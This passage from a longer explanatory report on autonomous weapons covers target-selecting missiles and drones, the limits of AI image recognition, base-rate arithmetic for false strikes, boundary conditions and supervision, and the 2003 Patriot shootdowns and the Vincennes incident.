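The Israeli Harpy instead searches for a radar to attack. If it detects several, it may use stored rules to decide which to attack first, according to Boulanin, and if it cannot find a high-priority target, it is supposed to move on to a secondary one. The feedback loop that guides its final dive does much the same job as the HARM's. But the Harpy must first find a target, and its users may learn which radar it attacked only afterwards, if at all. This is why the Harpy is a standard example in arguments over definitions.

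The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s is harder to classify. According to Work, crews fired it at an enemy ship, knowing the ship's direction and having estimated its distance. If the missile found nothing when it arrived, it flew a search pattern over the area the ship could have reached since launch. Work lists it among the autonomous weapons. Yet the crew had a particular ship in mind, as a crew firing an ordinary missile does, and the missile searched only because they did not know exactly where that ship would be.

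The missile could be called autonomous because the search area might well contain other ships that it could hit by mistake, or semi-autonomous because a person had chosen a target and hitting anything else would be an error. Both labels seem reasonable because the crew's control depends on the size of the search area, known as the acquisition basket. As the area grows, tactics can do less to ensure that the chosen ship is the only candidate, and at some point the crew's choice no longer has much influence on the outcome. The directive does not specify that point.

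The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), an American weapon that never entered service, was a clearer case. Its developers designed it after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers, which fired then quickly moved away. It could fly about 110 km, search some 160 square km and attack anything whose signature matched one in its target library. That area is only slightly larger than the 120 square km in the worked example, but nobody would have located a particular launcher beforehand. Work reports that the Pentagon's leaders considered the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially as the search became larger or longer. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

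### Brimstone, the Naval Strike Missile and LRASM

Some modern missiles that are not loitering munitions can also search for targets. One is the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, which attacks armoured vehicles. According to Boulanin, the crew gives the missile an area instead of a specific target, after judging whether civilians or friendly forces are at risk there. The missile's radar produces detailed images, and the missile reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Missiles fired together can coordinate to avoid all hitting the same vehicle. In 2017 Boulanin considered Brimstone the only guided munition in service that could select its own targets.

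A crew can also guide the Dual-Mode Brimstone with a laser, so the same missile can either home in on a vehicle that somebody is pointing the laser at or search for armoured vehicles that nobody has individually chosen. Its place in the table of guidance types depends on the mode in use. The Pentagon's directive does not bind the British, but Scharre points out that the 2023 text requires a review if a weapon has an autonomous mode at all, whichever mode the crew uses, unless one of the listed exceptions applies.

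Boulanin compares Brimstone's search to that of a loitering munition. The comparison holds for the seeker, which looks for a type of object in both cases, but is less convincing for how crews would use the missile. By Scharre and Horowitz's reasoning, a weapon that cannot search for long is worth firing only if the crew already has good reason to expect a target. Brimstone attacks a specific target group if reconnaissance has found a column of tanks and the crew confines the search to that column, but not if the crew fires it into a valley where tanks might be.

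The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile and its air-launched version, the Joint Strike Missile, search for ships. Operators turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models, which the missile uses to recognise a ship's class. The manufacturer, Kongsberg, says the probability of accidentally attacking a civilian ship is close to zero. Even if that is right, the missile recognises only a type of target. It may be able to exclude ferries and tankers, but it will not distinguish between two frigates of the same class.

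Much less is public about the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), an American weapon. Boulanin lists it among the few guided munitions with some ability to select targets, but found details scarce and the relationship between the missile and its operators unclear. The crew might assign one ship, which the missile's recognition software would help it find among others, or they might assign an area and a list of acceptable ship types. Both would fit Boulanin's description, but the directive would class the missile as semi-autonomous in the first case and autonomous in the second, though the hardware could be identical.

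### Rifles that time their own shots

Even a rifle can leave the timing of a shot to a computer-aided sight. TrackingPoint, an American company, began selling rifles with such a sight in 2013, and the Israeli company Smart Shooter makes a similar device called SMASH, which soldiers also use against small drones. The shooter marks a target in the sight and holds down the trigger. The computer tracks the target, calculates where the bullet would go, and fires when the rifle is aimed correctly.

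This is also a feedback loop, but it operates only before the rifle fires, and the bullet itself is unguided. The sight measures the error between the current aim and the required aim, the shooter corrects the aim, and the computer delays the shot until the error is small enough.

Once the shooter has chosen the target, the rifle's sight times the shot. It also has slight control over whether the rifle fires at all, since there is no shot if the aim never lines up. This control is usually brief, and the shooter can end it by releasing the trigger, for instance if a child runs in front of the target. The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to time the shot, and although its directive does not cover bullets, the same reasoning applies to the sight.

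Letting the computer choose when to fire can make a shot more accurate, because people tend to disturb their aim as they pull the trigger. But it doesn't correct a mistaken choice of target. If the shooter mistakes a farmer carrying a spade for a fighter and marks him, the computer will still time the shot to hit him.

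## How well can a weapon understand its surroundings?

A shooter using a computer-aided rifle sight must still recognise the target. A weapon that selects its own targets relies on sensors and software to recognise them. These can be very good at detecting that something is there without showing what is going on.

### Three levels of situational awareness

In 1988 Mica Endsley, an American engineer, defined situational awareness as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what it will do in the near future. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes this definition and cites a later review by Endsley, which found that situational awareness predicted how well people performed in 47 studies, some of them in military aviation.

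In the earlier example of the enemy radar truck at the edge of the wood, perceiving means noticing a truck. Comprehending means recognising that it is a working enemy radar, and perhaps that its crew have put down their rifles and are waving a white sheet. Projecting means foreseeing that the crew will stay where they are, or that a bus coming up the road will be next to the truck in 20 seconds.

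| Level | Missile seeker | Drone with image recognition | Trained soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Measures heat, sound or radio waves | Picks out shapes in a camera picture | Sees and hears, but poorly in the dark or at long range |
| Understanding | Nothing beyond matching a stored pattern | Gives each shape a label, such as "truck" or "person" | Can recognise that the crew is surrendering |
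| Projecting | Predicts the target's path from its motion | Usually the same | Can foresee what people will do from what they seem to want |

Federico Borsari of CEPA, a Washington think tank, says radar-homing missiles such as the HARM are built to strike predefined sets of targets and cannot depart from their programmed sequence. If a radar truck's crew surrender but leave the radar on, the missile's seeker receives the same signal as before.

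The table also shows that a machine does not have to master the levels in order. A missile can use a moving truck's speed and direction to steer towards where the truck will be in a few seconds. This is projection of a sort, but it requires almost no understanding. A soldier can also reason that a driver who has spotted the aircraft will probably turn towards the trees.

Schraagen argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that self-driving cars have had less trouble detecting objects than interpreting them in the context of driving. Schraagen's example of such interpretation is a driver who has the right of way but waits because a cyclist is approaching fast and avoiding eye contact.

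NATO's definition of autonomy requires "an evolving situational awareness" but, as Schraagen points out, does not explain what this would mean for a machine. The automatic guns designed in the 1970s to protect ships would meet this requirement if a constantly updated model of the target's features is enough, but probably very few weapons do if it requires comprehension in Endsley's sense.

### What a label leaves out

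Engineers train image-recognition software on many pictures that people have labelled. A program adjusts the software's internal numbers until the software's outputs mostly match the labels. A classifier then gives a new picture a score for every label on its list, and a detector also draws a box around each object. The designers choose a threshold score, so a weapon's target profile might be "any box with a score above 0.8 for 'tank'".

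The label "person" does not show whether someone is fighting, wounded or surrendering, although the law protects people who are surrendering. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article, reports critics' objection that machines cannot recognise the subtle cues that distinguish active fighters from people who are surrendering or already out of action.

A label for "person with raised hands" would also fit people waving to a friend or throwing something, and a wounded soldier lying still looks much like a sniper lying still. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes this kind of problem mathematically. The world is in one of several possible states, and each state produces a range of measurements. Where the ranges overlap, even a perfect measurement leaves some doubt about the state. Sensor noise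 adds more doubt, and the human may be able to observe some features that the machine cannot, or the other way round.

A better camera reduces the noise but not the overlap. Even a very sharp picture of the motionless soldier may not show whether he is unconscious or waiting for someone to come closer. A different kind of information would help more, such as whether he responds when another soldier shouts at him. The overlap makes people uncertain too, but they have more ways to find out than a drone that only takes pictures.

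### Recognising the field instead of the vehicle

Recognition software learns whatever separates the labels in its training pictures, which is not always the object. Shaya (2026) tested this in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, using synthetic aperture radar, which makes pictures of the ground from radar echoes, by day or night. The standard test is MSTAR, a set of radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle. Modern networks correctly identify the vehicle in about 99% of these pictures.

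Shaya blanked out the middle of every picture, including the vehicle, and left only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained on these pictures still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could do this because the ground in the training pictures closely resembled the ground in the test pictures.

A newer dataset, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on the two simplest, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on pictures from a city, a factory and woodland.

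| What the network received | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In the new scenes, the network was more accurate without the background, so the background had caused some of its errors. But even with the vehicle alone, its accuracy fell by more than 60 points, so most of the drop had some other cause. A larger model that had already been trained on about 180,000 radar pictures relied on the background even more and scored only 16.8% in the new scenes. Viewing angle also matters. In a separate test, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

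Choosing among 40 models of car, bus and lorry is much harder than telling a tank from a bus, so these results do not imply that a weapon would be wrong three times out of four. Still, a score of 97% in familiar places is poor evidence of what will happen elsewhere.

Shaya also removed some vehicle types from the training pictures for one angle. The network then labelled most pictures of the missing types as types it had trained on. An army probably has many pictures of its own tanks but few of the farm lorries in a distant country. Software with no suitable label for such a lorry may label it as something else, possibly something military.

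### Camouflage, cities and darkness

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how accurately it located and named vehicles, it scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The score was lowest, at 54.1, for vehicles covered with branches and leaves. The pictures were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly. The software's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, so the result is weaker evidence of whether a drone would overlook a hidden tank altogether.

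The researchers then used an image-generating model to add camouflage to some of the training pictures. This raised the score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, without lowering the score on uncamouflaged vehicles. Even crude black bars across the training pictures raised the score to 62.6. The best results came from imitating the camouflage used in the test, but an enemy can switch to another kind.

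People can also change how they move. In a 2023 book, Paul Scharre describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a system for detecting people. For six days, US Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up behind a small fir tree. Scharre told Task & Purpose (*Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*) that the test did not reflect what AI could do even in 2023, so it is a poor guide to today's systems. Phil Root, the DARPA official who described the test to Scharre, also made a point that is less dated. A tank looks like a tank even when it moves, but a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon. Vehicles are therefore easier for a weapon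 to recognise than people are.

Cities are difficult for software that detects vehicles from the air, even when nobody is hiding. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), Panev, Jeon and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory trained three kinds of vehicle detector on each of three collections of aerial pictures. They tested the nine resulting detectors on 5,453 artificial pictures covering nine kinds of landscape. All nine did worse than their own average in urban scenes, and seven did so in industrial scenes.

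Adding a few thousand real pictures of the landscapes where the detectors did poorly raised their overall scores by up to 13 points. Adding the same number of pictures without regard to these weaknesses made two of the three detectors worse in most landscapes. Someone therefore has to find out what the training data lacks, because more data is not enough by itself.

In an earlier study, some of the same researchers used artificial training pictures to adapt vehicle detectors to a new region. This improved detection there by 4 to 23% (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*). To make the artificial pictures, the researchers needed real ones from that region, each labelled by whether it contained a vehicle. An army can collect these before a planned operation, but perhaps not before a sudden one.

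The German research institute GIGA (2026) goes further, stating that autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban areas. The laboratory results make this plausible but cannot confirm it, because they concern vehicles and research software.

Darkness can make a detector fail without warning. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that find people in drone pictures for search and rescue, using simulated rain, smoke, floods and poor light at various strengths. On one set of pictures, rain made the detectors miss at most 11% of the people they would otherwise have found. When the simulated light fell to about a twentieth of normal, all three found nobody. On 300 real night pictures, software found 2 of 759 people.

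Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this failure silent, because an empty field and a field full of undetected people produce the same output. The failure would be especially dangerous in a weapon that checks for bystanders before it strikes. The weapon might still find a tank by radar while its camera software failed to detect the people nearby.

Many military sensors detect heat instead of visible light, which helps at night, but the software that interprets their images still depends on its training data. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested software that finds drones in heat-camera pictures. On one dataset, 3% of detections were false when the software had trained on pictures from the same source, and up to 76% were false when it had trained on pictures from other sources. Automatic changes in the camera's contrast could also make the software suddenly lose a drone.

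### Models that interpret whole scenes

Detectors are improving at unfamiliar pictures. *LEVIRDet* (2026) introduced a detector for satellite and aerial pictures that covers 159 types of object. It scored 54.6 on one dataset it had not been trained on, against 37.0 for the best rival. *LiG-DETR* (2026) reported an average score of 29.1% on scenes in sunshine, dusk, fog, night and rain that its training had not covered, 5 points above a strong competitor. Such scores combine several kinds of error, so 29.1% is not the share of objects the detector found, but they leave a lot of room for improvement.

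A bigger change is the arrival of vision-language models, which combine image recognition with a chatbot's command of language and can answer questions about a picture in words. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot identify three men standing next to a truck with their hands up unless somebody created a label for that. A vision-language model can at least try to describe the scene without one.

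*Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of these models on drone pictures, dividing the tasks into perception, understanding and reasoning. These categories resemble Endsley's three levels, except that Endsley's top level concerns what will happen next, while "reasoning" in *Drone-PUR* mostly means explaining the present scene, such as why all the ducks on a farm have gathered in the pond.

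Larger models generally did better, but most were still poor at judging positions and directions, such as which way a pedestrian was facing, and at combining views from two drones. Over 90% of the relevant details took up less than 1% of the picture. Models that perceived details well nearly always reasoned well too. Training two small models on drone pictures raised their scores by about 18 points, so some of the weakness seems to come from a lack of suitable training examples.

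Acting on a scene also takes time. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could control simulated drones when given instructions such as "go to the white car". The best overall, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded in 64.4% of runs. It reached 87.5% when the target was visible and stationary, but only 47.5% when it had to find a moving target first. It recognised the targets well enough but took about 3.5 seconds per step, in which time a lorry at 40 km/h covers nearly 40 metres. GPT-5, which took 1.4 seconds per step, succeeded in 65% of the runs where it had to find a moving target.

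Splitting the work between a slow model and a faster one could reduce this problem. In Park and colleagues' tests with four drones, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50% of runs when it controlled all the drones directly, and in 93% when it only gave orders and a faster model flew each drone. A weapon could combine a fast tracker with a slower model that checks the scene for bystanders or signs of surrender. Slowness is therefore probably not a lasting obstacle to using these models in weapons. However, none of these drone tests measured whether the models would judge surrender correctly.

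### Why the same detector can be good in one place and bad in another

Even if a detector's error rates are known and constant, it can be right about most of the vehicles it flags as military in one place and wrong about most of them in another. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector flags 95% of military vehicles and mistakenly flags 3% of civilian ones. A drone carries it over two areas with 1,000 vehicles each. There are 20 military vehicles on the roads around a town and 900 near the front line.

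| | Around the town | Near the front |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 20 | 900 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 19 | 855 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged by mistake | About 29 | 3 |
| Share of flags that are right | 39% | 99.7% |

If the drone attacked everything the detector flagged around the town, it would hit about three civilian vehicles for every two military ones, a ratio hardly anyone would accept. Near the front, it would hit one civilian vehicle for every 285 military ones, which a commander might well accept.

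A flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 0.95 / 0.03, or about 32. Around the town the odds start at 20 to 980, so a flag raises them to only about 2 to 3. For 99% of flags to be right, about three quarters of the vehicles in the area would have to be military. This is one reason for confining such weapons to places with few civilians.

A civilian driver has the same 3% chance of being flagged in either place. The front is "better" in that it has fewer civilians to hit and more military vehicles.

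The drone could look at each vehicle twice and count only those it flags both times. If the errors on the two looks were independent, this would cut the false alarm rate from 3% to 0.09%, and about 95% of the double flags around the town would be right. But a van that resembles a military lorry in one picture will usually resemble one in the next, so the real gain would be smaller. A different sensor or a person is more likely than a second look to catch the error, because they make different mistakes.

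The example also assumes that the error rates stay the same everywhere, which is doubtful given the tests of new scenes, camouflage and darkness. Suppose that in an unfamiliar town the detector flags only 80% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 10% of civilian ones. It would then flag 16 military vehicles and 98 civilian ones, so only 14% of its flags would be right.

### Could a machine perceive better than a frightened soldier?

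A fair comparison must include human mistakes. A soldier at a checkpoint at night, at the end of a 20-hour shift, might see a car approaching without slowing down and have a few seconds to decide whether it contains a bomb or a family that has not noticed the sign. A machine does not get tired or fear for its life, and an infrared camera can show how many people are in the road when the soldier sees only headlights. Borsari writes that armed forces use AI partly to offset fatigue and reduce the amount of information operators have to handle.

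The arithmetic in the town road example also applies to soldiers. If nearly all the cars at a checkpoint are harmless, a soldier who mistakes only 3% of the harmless ones for threats will still raise mostly false alarms.

Part of the machine's advantage comes from being expendable rather than from perceiving more. A robot at the checkpoint could let the car come closer because its owners would lose only a robot. But so could a remote-controlled robot, whose operator sits safely in a base with the same infrared picture. Soldiers' fear is therefore a good reason to improve sensors and move people out of danger, but a weaker reason to let a machine choose the target, unless the machine also outperforms a safe and rested operator.

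In early 2026, AI models were worse than people at some visual tasks. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026) tested both on questions about small objects in three sets of aerial pictures. The best models scored about 10 to 22 points below the people. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. The people tested were presumably not in combat, and a tired soldier would do worse than they did, but the study does not measure how much worse.

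A convincing comparison of soldiers and machines would show both the same scenes, each with the sensors they would have in the field. Some of the soldiers would be short of sleep and under stress. The scenes would include a realistic share of civilians, people who are surrendering or wounded, and opponents free to try tricks such as hiding under cardboard boxes. The results would count missed fighters and wrongly flagged civilians separately. A third group of soldiers should use the machine as an adviser, since the two together may do better than either alone.

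Such a test would have to be large. If a machine makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 99% of flags to be right around the town in the example, the detector would have to flag fewer than about 1 in 5,000 civilian vehicles. Showing this with 95% confidence would take a test on about 15,000 different civilian vehicles, in conditions like those around the town, with no false alarms.

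## How can limits and supervisors confine a weapon?

No army can test recognition software on every vehicle, landscape and trick it will meet, so armed forces also set boundary conditions, limits fixed in advance on where, when, for how long, against what and how often a weapon may act. Another safeguard is a supervisor who watches the weapon and can stop it.

### The limits one by one

The commander who sends a drone to look for enemy radars in a valley can restrict it to certain types of target. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, suggests that the Pentagon could forbid autonomous weapons from attacking people, or wheeled military vehicles that look much like civilian ones. A stricter rule would allow only distinctive targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles. Deveraux thinks this would make the weapons much less useful, and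 would rather ban a few things outright and leave commanders to judge the rest.

The area can have two borders, an outer one for flying and an inner one for striking, so that the drone may cross a village on its way but not attack anything there. The protection this gives depends on what lies inside the inner border. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, which Deveraux quotes, the American delegation imagined a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex and compared it to artillery. The comparison is fair because the whole complex is a military objective, so it matters less which part the weapon hits than it would in a valley with farms.

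A time limit reduces how many objects the drone comes across. It also limits how out of date the commander's knowledge can get, since a road that was empty at dawn may be full of people going to market by nine.

Limiting the number of strikes helps most when the software keeps making the same mistake. If it mistakes one weather radar for a military radar, it will probably do the same with every other weather radar of that model. A drone that explodes on its target can make this mistake only once, but a group of twenty with the same software can make it twenty times. If the commander allows the group only one strike at first, somebody can check the result before the others attack.

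A rule against striking when civilians are present is harder to apply than a limit on time or the number of strikes. The drone can track time and strikes itself, but a person or a sensor has to check for civilians. People can check before launch, but their information may be out of date by the time of the strike. A camera can check just before the strike, but it may miss people in the dark.

The commander must also decide whether a drone that loses contact should carry on, circle without striking, fly home or destroy itself. If jamming sends every drone home, the enemy has an easy defence. But nobody can call back a drone that carries on, even if a school bus stops beside the radar.

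### The American time-and-area clause

Finally, a weapon needs a rule for when to stop or ask its operator. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy requires testing and training that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant constraints, consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

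The clause requires a weapon to keep to the area and time its commander intends, but sets no maximum for either. A commander can send a drone to search a whole province for two days and still comply, provided that the drone stays in the province and stops after two days. The clause also requires the weapon to detect when it has reached its limits, which is easy for time but harder for area if the enemy is interfering with satellite navigation.

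Deveraux interprets the clause to mean that a weapon that cannot reach an operator must return to base or destroy itself, and warns that this requirement burdens units where communications are poor. The wording seems less strict, since a drone that stopped its attack and kept circling would also have terminated the engagement.

### How limits add up

Limits work better in combination because their effects multiply. The drone in the earlier example searches 1,500 square km of sea in five hours, with an average of one look-alike per 100 square km. Suppose that no enemy ship is there and that the software wrongly accepts 5% of look-alikes. If the look-alikes are scattered at random, the chance that the drone attacks one of them is 1 − e^(−0.05*n*), where *n* is the average number of look-alikes in the search area.

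| Limits | Average number of look-alikes | Chance of a wrong strike |
|---|---|---|
| Five hours' search | 15 | 53% |
| One hour's search | 3 | 14% |
| One hour's search in emptier water (one look-alike per 1,000 square km) | 0.3 | 1.5% |

Better software could reduce the risk as much as a shorter search. If it wrongly accepted only 1% of look-alikes, the chance of a wrong strike in five hours would also be 14%. A commander can therefore make up for mediocre recognition with narrow limits, but in one hour the drone covers only a fifth of the area it would cover in five, so it is much less likely to find an enemy ship.

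### Why ships can let a gun choose its targets

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is an American warship's last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy, it is the only close-in weapon in service that can, on its own, search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage threats, and then assess whether it has destroyed them. That is almost the whole kill chain, yet the Phalanx is much less controversial than a drone that hunts for radars.

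One reason is that a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last 3 km in 10 seconds, which leaves the crew little time to decide whether to fire. They may die if they do nothing and the missile is real. Another reason is that very few civilian objects fly fast and low over the sea straight towards a warship. The gun also has a short range, and in the open ocean there is usually nobody else within it. The crew switches it on when they expect an attack and can stop it if something looks wrong.

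These reasons have more to do with the circumstances than with the gun. The same gun and software would be much more dangerous to bystanders in a busy harbour. The type of target matters too, because the current version can also engage helicopters, drones and small, fast boats. A boat speeding towards a warship might be full of explosives, or it might belong to a fisherman who has not understood a radio warning. A crew could sensibly let the gun choose which incoming missiles to fire at but insist on deciding for themselves which boats to fire at.

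The US Department of Defense normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. It waives this requirement for weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target only objects, not people.

### What a boundary cannot do

A geographic boundary limits where a weapon strikes, but it does not ensure that everything inside is a proper target. Deveraux imagines loitering munitions above a road that the enemy must use for ammunition and fuel. They might attack whenever three or more vehicles travel together, or when they detect a vehicle carrying bulk fuel. This would work on a road that only the enemy uses. But three aid lorries, or three cars of fleeing families, would also meet the first condition, and a civilian fuel tanker might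 meet the second. The planners have assumed that no civilians will use the road, and the munitions cannot detect whether that assumption is wrong.

Facts can also change after the commander has set the limits. In the earlier example from Just Security, a tank formation scatters before a swarm of drones arrives to attack it. The drones could obey every limit by staying inside their assigned area, arriving on time and attacking only tanks of the right model. But one tank's crew may have since surrendered, and another may have parked beside a hospital. According to Just Security, even the assigned area does not settle whether the drones had permission to attack, and if they broke the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack was responsible.

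A limit on the age of the sighting would help. A tank moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere in an area of more than 500 square km 20 minutes after it was seen, but only about 35 square km after 5 minutes. The commander could order that permission to attack lapses 5 minutes after the last sighting unless a sensor has tracked the tanks continuously. Without that tracking, drones that took 20 minutes to arrive would need permission again. The time-and-area clause would require the drones to comply with such a limit if the commander set one, but it doesn't require the commander to set one.

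A human pilot who found the tanks scattered would also face a difficult choice, but might know why the commander wanted to attack them. If the aim was to stop an advance, the pilot could see that tanks hiding in a wood were no longer advancing. Western armies rely on this kind of understanding in "mission command", in which commanders explain the purpose of an operation and leave much of the method to their subordinates. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should increasingly command autonomous systems in this way instead of controlling each action, but acknowledges that machines can meet some of the principles of mission command only in certain contexts. A drone that has only a target profile and a search area has no information about the purpose of the attack.

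### Permission that shrinks and returns

Limits can also depend on how well the weapon is working. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes that a weapon lose permission to strike as soon as its evidence becomes unreliable, and regain it only after passing a stricter test.

Suppose a drone's radio link drops and smoke obscures its camera, so its software withdraws permission to attack. If the link flickers back a few seconds later and one good reading is enough to restore permission, the drone may switch back and forth between "attack" and "do not attack". A thermostat avoids similar switching around 20 degrees by turning the heating on at 19 and off at 21, a technique engineers call hysteresis.

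A stricter test can greatly reduce the chance that the drone regains permission by mistake during jamming. Suppose, for illustration, that the drone checks its sensors once a second and that each reading during jamming has a 10% chance of looking good by luck. If one good reading restores permission, the chance that the drone regains it within a minute is 99.8%. If the drone needs five good readings in a row, that chance falls to about 1 in 2,000.

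This calculation assumes that the good readings occur by chance. An enemy who knew the rule could stop jamming for five seconds on purpose, perhaps while showing the drone a decoy. Oktenli therefore suggests that recovery may also require confirmation from an independent source, or new input from an operator. The right rule depends on the weapon, because a loitering drone can easily wait five seconds, but the same wait would use up half of the ten seconds a ship's gun has to stop a missile.

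Oktenli would have designers list the evidence a weapon needs for each action and write separate rules for losing and regaining permission. Restored permission would apply only to the evidence that justified it, so if the drone lost track of one truck and found another, it would need permission again. This rule would help in the case of the scattered tanks, because permission to attack a tank would lapse once the sensors lost track of it. Oktenli would also have testers try to trick the weapon into regaining permission too early.

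If jamming reduces a weapon's authority to attack, the enemy could try to protect everything by jamming all the time. Oktenli replies that the enemy will jam anyway, and that leaving full authority with a weapon whose information is uncertain "simply converts uncertainty into permission". A jammed weapon could still navigate, keep watching, relay data or fly home. It could also attack some types of target if several independent sensors on board agreed. Jamming would still give the enemy some protection, and the commander would have to decide whether fewer wrong strikes were worth that. Oktenli's article reports no tests showing how much protection the enemy would gain or how many wrong strikes would be avoided.

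### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

If the limits fail, a supervisor may still be able to stop the weapon. The record of the Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, shows how hard this can be. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on an army psychologist's more than 35 years of experience with such systems. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriots operate lower down, where friendly aircraft fly.

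Limiting a weapon to one type of target does not help if the weapon mistakes something else for that type. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but they had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. They still shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, because the software reported missiles that did not exist.

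The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to Energy Daily's summary of the British inquiry, the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had failed, and the Patriot battery lacked the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The software also relied on generic criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which did not take into account that such an attack was unlikely because no Iraqi aircraft were flying.

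FlightGlobal reported that the battery was working in "autonomous mode" because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the region. This probably means it was cut off from its headquarters, not that it had no crew. The newly trained operators believed they were defending themselves and destroyed the aircraft from 25 km away.

Two days later, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews. The Defense Science Board mentions an American aircraft that mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. This was probably the same incident.

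After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference then created a false ballistic missile on the radar. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

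So the last human act before the launch was an order from someone who did not mean to fire. The safeguard failed because the officer either did not know or forgot which mode the batteries were in. An army board later recommended a reprimand for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the evidence looked much clearer afterwards than it had at the time.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas that Patriots protected. The Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. Even at that low rate, there were so few real missiles that friendly aircraft made up two of the eleven targets engaged, or 18%, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. This is the same base-rate effect as with the civilian vehicles around the town. The Patriots also engaged all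 nine enemy missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

The Defense Science Board found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the operators mostly had friendly aircraft overhead. The board recommended giving them more control. Hawley doubts that more control is enough, because people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works. An army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators become less attentive and lose practice, and they need time to understand the situation when something goes wrong.

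Hawley still supports a high level of automation against large salvos of missiles, which could overwhelm human operators. The crew must then learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require.

### When people overrule a machine that is right

People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and decided that it was hostile. Humans decided to fire, so requiring a person to approve every attack would not have saved the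 passengers.

The Patriot crews trusted their system when it was wrong, while the crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake of distrusting a system that was right. Telling operators to be more sceptical would have helped the Patriot crews but made the *Vincennes* case worse. Operators need a way to check whether the system is right, such as a separate source of information and enough time to consult it.

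### Experiments on automation bias

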